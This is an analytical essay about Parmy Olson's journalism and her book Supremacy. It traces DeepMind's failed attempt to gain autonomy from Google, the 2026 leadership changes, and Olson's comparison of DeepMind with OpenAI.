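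The merger went better commercially than many people expected. The two teams had been rivals, eight time zones apart, but Mallaby reckons they overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* reported insiders' claims that the focus on commercial products frustrated Hassabis, and that he had considered leaving Google before the merger. If so, his confidence in working from inside Google wavered.

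On 5 August 2026, with Gemini 3.5 Pro months late, Google changed the lab's leadership. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". That will be harder now that he no longer runs the lab.

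Some employees saw the lower title as a further loss of standing for the once-independent lab, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Research autonomy would let the lab decide what to study, but the founders had wanted a say in who controlled the results.

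## What the book "Supremacy" took from this reporting

Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* follows Demis Hassabis at DeepMind and Sam Altman at OpenAI. It won the Financial Times and Schroders prize for best business book of the year, according to NBR's *The two men who created artificial intelligence*. The DeepMind half grew out of her May 2021 report, but it is much harder to show that the book drew on her Engineer.ai investigation.

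### Sources she already had

*Dominavimas* (Olson, 2025), the book's Lithuanian edition, ends with a note about the author that links the book to her Journal reporting. The note repeats the claim that she was first to report the spin-out plan and presents the book as a broader account of the forces behind that plan. In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson likewise named DeepMind's attempt to break away as one reason for writing the book. She explained that people already knew OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, but fewer knew about DeepMind. ChatGPT's release prompted the book, and she sent the idea to her agent about a month later.

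In the book's note on sources, Olson credits conversations with hundreds of people over her years at Forbes, the Journal and Bloomberg. She also thanks former DeepMind and OpenAI staff, some of them senior executives, who talked to her for hours. She does not say which of these conversations date from her time at the Journal, and her published interviews do not explain how she met her DeepMind sources. Some of the sources for the 2021 report probably also helped with the book, but this is an inference. The chapters' lists of published sources do not settle the question, because they cite Hodson's 2019 article and several Journal reports by Olson's colleagues but none of her own.

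The most important new finding is that Google had signed a term sheet for the $15 billion. Olson told the podcast Keen On America, in the week of the 2024 American election, that she learned this while reporting for the book. She therefore published the figure two years before Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, so his use of it is weaker confirmation than if he had found it first.

In the same interview she said she had written a long investigative story about Mustafa Suleyman for the Journal and thought she had broken the news. Citations credit that story to Rob Copeland, so the two may have worked on it together. If they did, she had sources inside DeepMind some months before the talks ended. But she was speaking from memory, and she also dated Google's purchase of the lab to 2015, a year too late.

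Olson kept most of her sources anonymous because they feared the consequences of speaking. She interviewed Hassabis and Altman on the record, and the book marks such interviews by quoting people in the present tense. Her descriptions of the unnamed sources are often more useful than the Journal's "people familiar with the matter". For example, in *Battle to Win the AI Race*, an extract published in Outlook Business, she writes that Reid Hoffman wanted Altman and Hassabis to "smoke the peace pipe", and attributes this to someone who heard him say it. Readers can tell how close that person was to the conversation, though not whether they had a grudge.

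### The 2022 column on staff complaints

Between the report and the book, Olson wrote a Bloomberg column about a former DeepMind employee who had published an open letter. The woman said that a senior colleague had sexually harassed her for several months and that the lab took almost a year to resolve her complaint. During that time, the colleague received a promotion and a company award. Olson reported in *Google AI Unit's High Ideals Are Tainted With Secrecy* that DeepMind had also threatened the woman with disciplinary action if she discussed the complaint with her manager or colleagues.

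DeepMind admitted that the threat was wrong and said it had dismissed the person she accused, without severance pay. It denied being deliberately secretive and blamed the delay partly on the pandemic. Olson also interviewed Matt Whaley, a union officer who had advised DeepMind staff and found them unusually afraid of speaking to management compared with workers at other technology companies. One complaint and one officer's impression are limited evidence about a whole workplace, but DeepMind's admission makes the central allegation hard to dismiss.

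The 2021 report was about who would control DeepMind's technology. Olson's column contrasted the lab's promise to "benefit humanity" with its behaviour, and argued that an organisation with such high ideals might find it especially hard to see wrongdoing in its own offices. She recommended ending confidentiality clauses in harassment settlements.

*Supremacy* describes the secrecy around DeepMind's plan to leave Google. Managers told staff not to discuss the plan even among themselves, sometimes called it by the code name "watermelon", and advised staff to use encrypted apps such as Signal rather than Google's Gmail. Secrecy was also a theme of Olson's column, though no source says that the column led her to this material.

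### The autonomy talks, retold

In 2021 Olson reported that DeepMind's founders wanted the legal structure of a nonprofit. *Supremacy* describes a series of plans. The founders first hoped to run an autonomous unit, and then Google offered to make DeepMind a separate Alphabet company with its own profit and loss accounts. Google withdrew that offer and proposed a partial separation. The founders developed this into a "global interest company", modelled on the United Nations and the Gates Foundation. Alphabet would have kept a stake and received an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's inventions in its search business. Most of the lab's money and staff would have gone to problems such as disease and climate change. The founders later settled on a company limited by guarantee.

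This sequence suggests that the founders' demands grew. Google would have kept a stake in the global interest company, but would have had none under the later plan. Meanwhile, AI was becoming more valuable to Google. Olson does not make this argument, but it helps to explain how a plan Google once put in writing could become unacceptable.

The book also gives much more detail on who would have overseen the lab. It names Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai as Alphabet's three members of the nine-person board that Mallaby later described. Six independent trustees would have sat on a separate board, above the day-to-day business, to protect DeepMind's social and ethical mission. The lab would have published their names and decisions. The founders approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, among others, and some of the people they asked agreed to serve.

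The new review board that DeepMind got instead looks slightly worse in the book than in the original report. In 2021 Olson wrote that its members would be mostly senior Google executives. In 2024 she wrote that they would all be Google executives, with nobody from DeepMind. She may have learned more in between or dropped a qualification. The difference matters because even one DeepMind member could have raised objections at board meetings.

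She also became firmer about the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the lab. The 2021 article left open what became of the board, but she told Keen On America that it "never actually happened". Hodson's source had insisted that the board had solid legal backing. Both accounts could be true if Google signed a binding agreement but the board never began work.

Olson's reporting for the book also revealed weaknesses in the founders' plan for independence. Suleyman wanted legally binding limits on Google, but neither he nor the other managers could explain how they would work. Nobody could tell staff whether DeepMind could sue if Google used its AI for military purposes. Managers asked employees to draft rules against using the technology for bad ends but couldn't define what those ends were. When DeepMind had almost a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics.

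Her explanation of Google's refusal changed too. In 2021 she reported that Google objected because it had already spent so much. The book still cites the cost, noting that DeepMind's annual loss had grown to nearly what Google paid for the lab, but adds that Google withdrew its earlier offer of a separate Alphabet company because AI had become too important to its business. Hassabis then lost his protector when Page stepped down, and Pichai wanted DeepMind's work to strengthen search and advertising. Olson's new explanation is close to the one Mallaby published two years later.

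Some former staff suspected that Google had never intended to let DeepMind go. One former senior executive told Olson that the talks were a five-year effort to suffocate the lab by encouraging it to grow until it could not leave. But Hassabis had told colleagues that Pichai signed the term sheet himself, and Google could have backed out of it without any secret strategy. A simpler explanation is that Page was willing to let the lab go but Pichai, once in charge, was not.

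The two books seem to disagree about Hoffman. Mallaby writes that he pledged money for a spin-out, whereas Olson writes that he urged the founders to stay with Google because its interests differed from theirs and it might never approve their plan. He could have done both at different times, but neither account establishes whether or when he changed his mind.

### The parallel with OpenAI

The book's biggest addition is the comparison with OpenAI. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because Musk feared that Google would control AGI alone. When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI lost its main source of money, and Altman began looking for investors instead of donors. He made what Olson calls a Faustian bargain with Microsoft, which could also supply the computing power OpenAI needed.

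DeepMind went the opposite way, starting as a company, selling itself to Google and then trying to become something like a nonprofit. Both labs still ended up dependent on a technology giant, and Olson argues from this that large companies generally absorb the safety missions of the labs they fund. She described this to Hendrix as a "gravitational pull", and said she would have called the book *Governance* if anyone would have bought it under that title.

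Reviewers mostly accepted this reading. The Kirkus review of *Supremacy* describes the "gradual erosion" of both men's idealism, and in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson* the journalist Andrew Hill summarises Olson's view that corporate interests "corralled" them.

Part of this framing may be older than Olson's work at the Journal. In the book she compares DeepMind's founders with those of WhatsApp, who sold their messaging app to Facebook, watched Facebook weaken their privacy promises, and came to regret the sale. She had covered the sale and its aftermath for Forbes, though she doesn't say in her notes that this earlier work shaped her view of DeepMind.

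The comparison also overlooks an important difference, which is that Altman chose to make a deal with Microsoft, while Google made the decision for DeepMind's founders in 2021, after they had chosen to sell the lab in 2014. The phrase "gravitational pull" makes both outcomes sound inevitable and obscures who was responsible. Olson has been inconsistent about this. She told Keen On America that she saw no bad intent in either man, but in *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation* she called their ethics boards a "whitewash", which implies an attempt to hide something. The evidence in her book fits good intentions better, since the founders spent years on lawyers, bankers and detailed plans.

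Olson gives some space to the case against independence. Suleyman eventually decided he would rather have AGI controlled by Google than by a handful of people at DeepMind, because a public company has thousands of shareholders and employees who can influence it. He had in mind the staff protests that led Google to abandon a Pentagon contract in 2018. Olson replies that speaking out inside Google is exhausting and risky, and cites two researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who lost their jobs after warning about large language models.

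Later events support Olson's claim about commercial pressure better than her claim about absorption. Microsoft did not absorb OpenAI. According to Axios, OpenAI was testing advertisements by March 2026, before a planned stock market listing, and expected to lose $14 billion that year. A lab can evidently drift towards profit without a parent company forcing it to. Olson also doubted that Anthropic would stay independent. It took large investments from Google and Amazon but still refused the Pentagon's terms, so dependence on a large company's money did not determine its every decision.

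### Whether her scepticism survived

At the Journal, Olson had questioned a company's claims about its AI by asking who actually wrote the code. In his Los Angeles Times review, *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Hiltzik thought *Supremacy* was not sceptical enough. He admired the reporting and the portraits of Altman and Hassabis, but found Olson "overly captivated" by AI's potential for much of the book. He thought she neglected the long history of AI hype and waited until about halfway through to seriously consider that the technology might fall short of its makers' claims.

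The host of Keen On America described the review as a complaint that Olson had not dealt with ethics. She disagreed, pointing to a section on ethics in the middle of the book and calling the last quarter "almost like a polemic". She answered his question well, but Hiltzik's main complaint was about hype, and a writer can condemn the harm a technology does while still believing too much of what its makers say about it.

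In the prologue to *Supremacy*, Olson accuses AI companies of misleading the public about their products and argues that science-fiction scenarios distract people from less dramatic harms. She describes an image generator that drew women in revealing clothes, chief executives as white men and criminals as Black men. She writes that companies were building such tools into media, phones and legal systems, with almost no regulation, because they were racing each other for growth. Her publisher's description on Apple Books also presents "the profit-driven spread of flawed and biased technology" as the book's central warning.

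She is also sceptical about DeepMind's publicity, and describes Hassabis as a skilled marketer who could present modest research as a world-changing discovery. In a later chapter, she explains that language models predict likely sequences of words, and criticises the belief that they are conscious. In her interview with Hendrix, she expected people to declare within ten years that AGI had arrived, largely because the term is so vague. Engineer.ai had benefited from similar vagueness when it counted a decision tree as AI.

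Hiltzik is right about the book's order, since several chapters about the founders' ambitions follow the prologue's warnings. But he also suggested that AI might fade like earlier fashions, and it has not. Olson was right to treat the technology as powerful, which made her questions about its owners more important.

Olson was sceptical about different things in *Supremacy* than in her Engineer.ai investigation. The systems in the book did generate the text and images their makers advertised, so she asked what they had learned from, whom they harmed and who profited. For this she relied more on academic research and other journalists' investigations, including Time's report on the Kenyan workers OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic. She could not inspect the training data herself, and complains in the book that it is easier to find out what is in a bag of Doritos than in a large language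 model.
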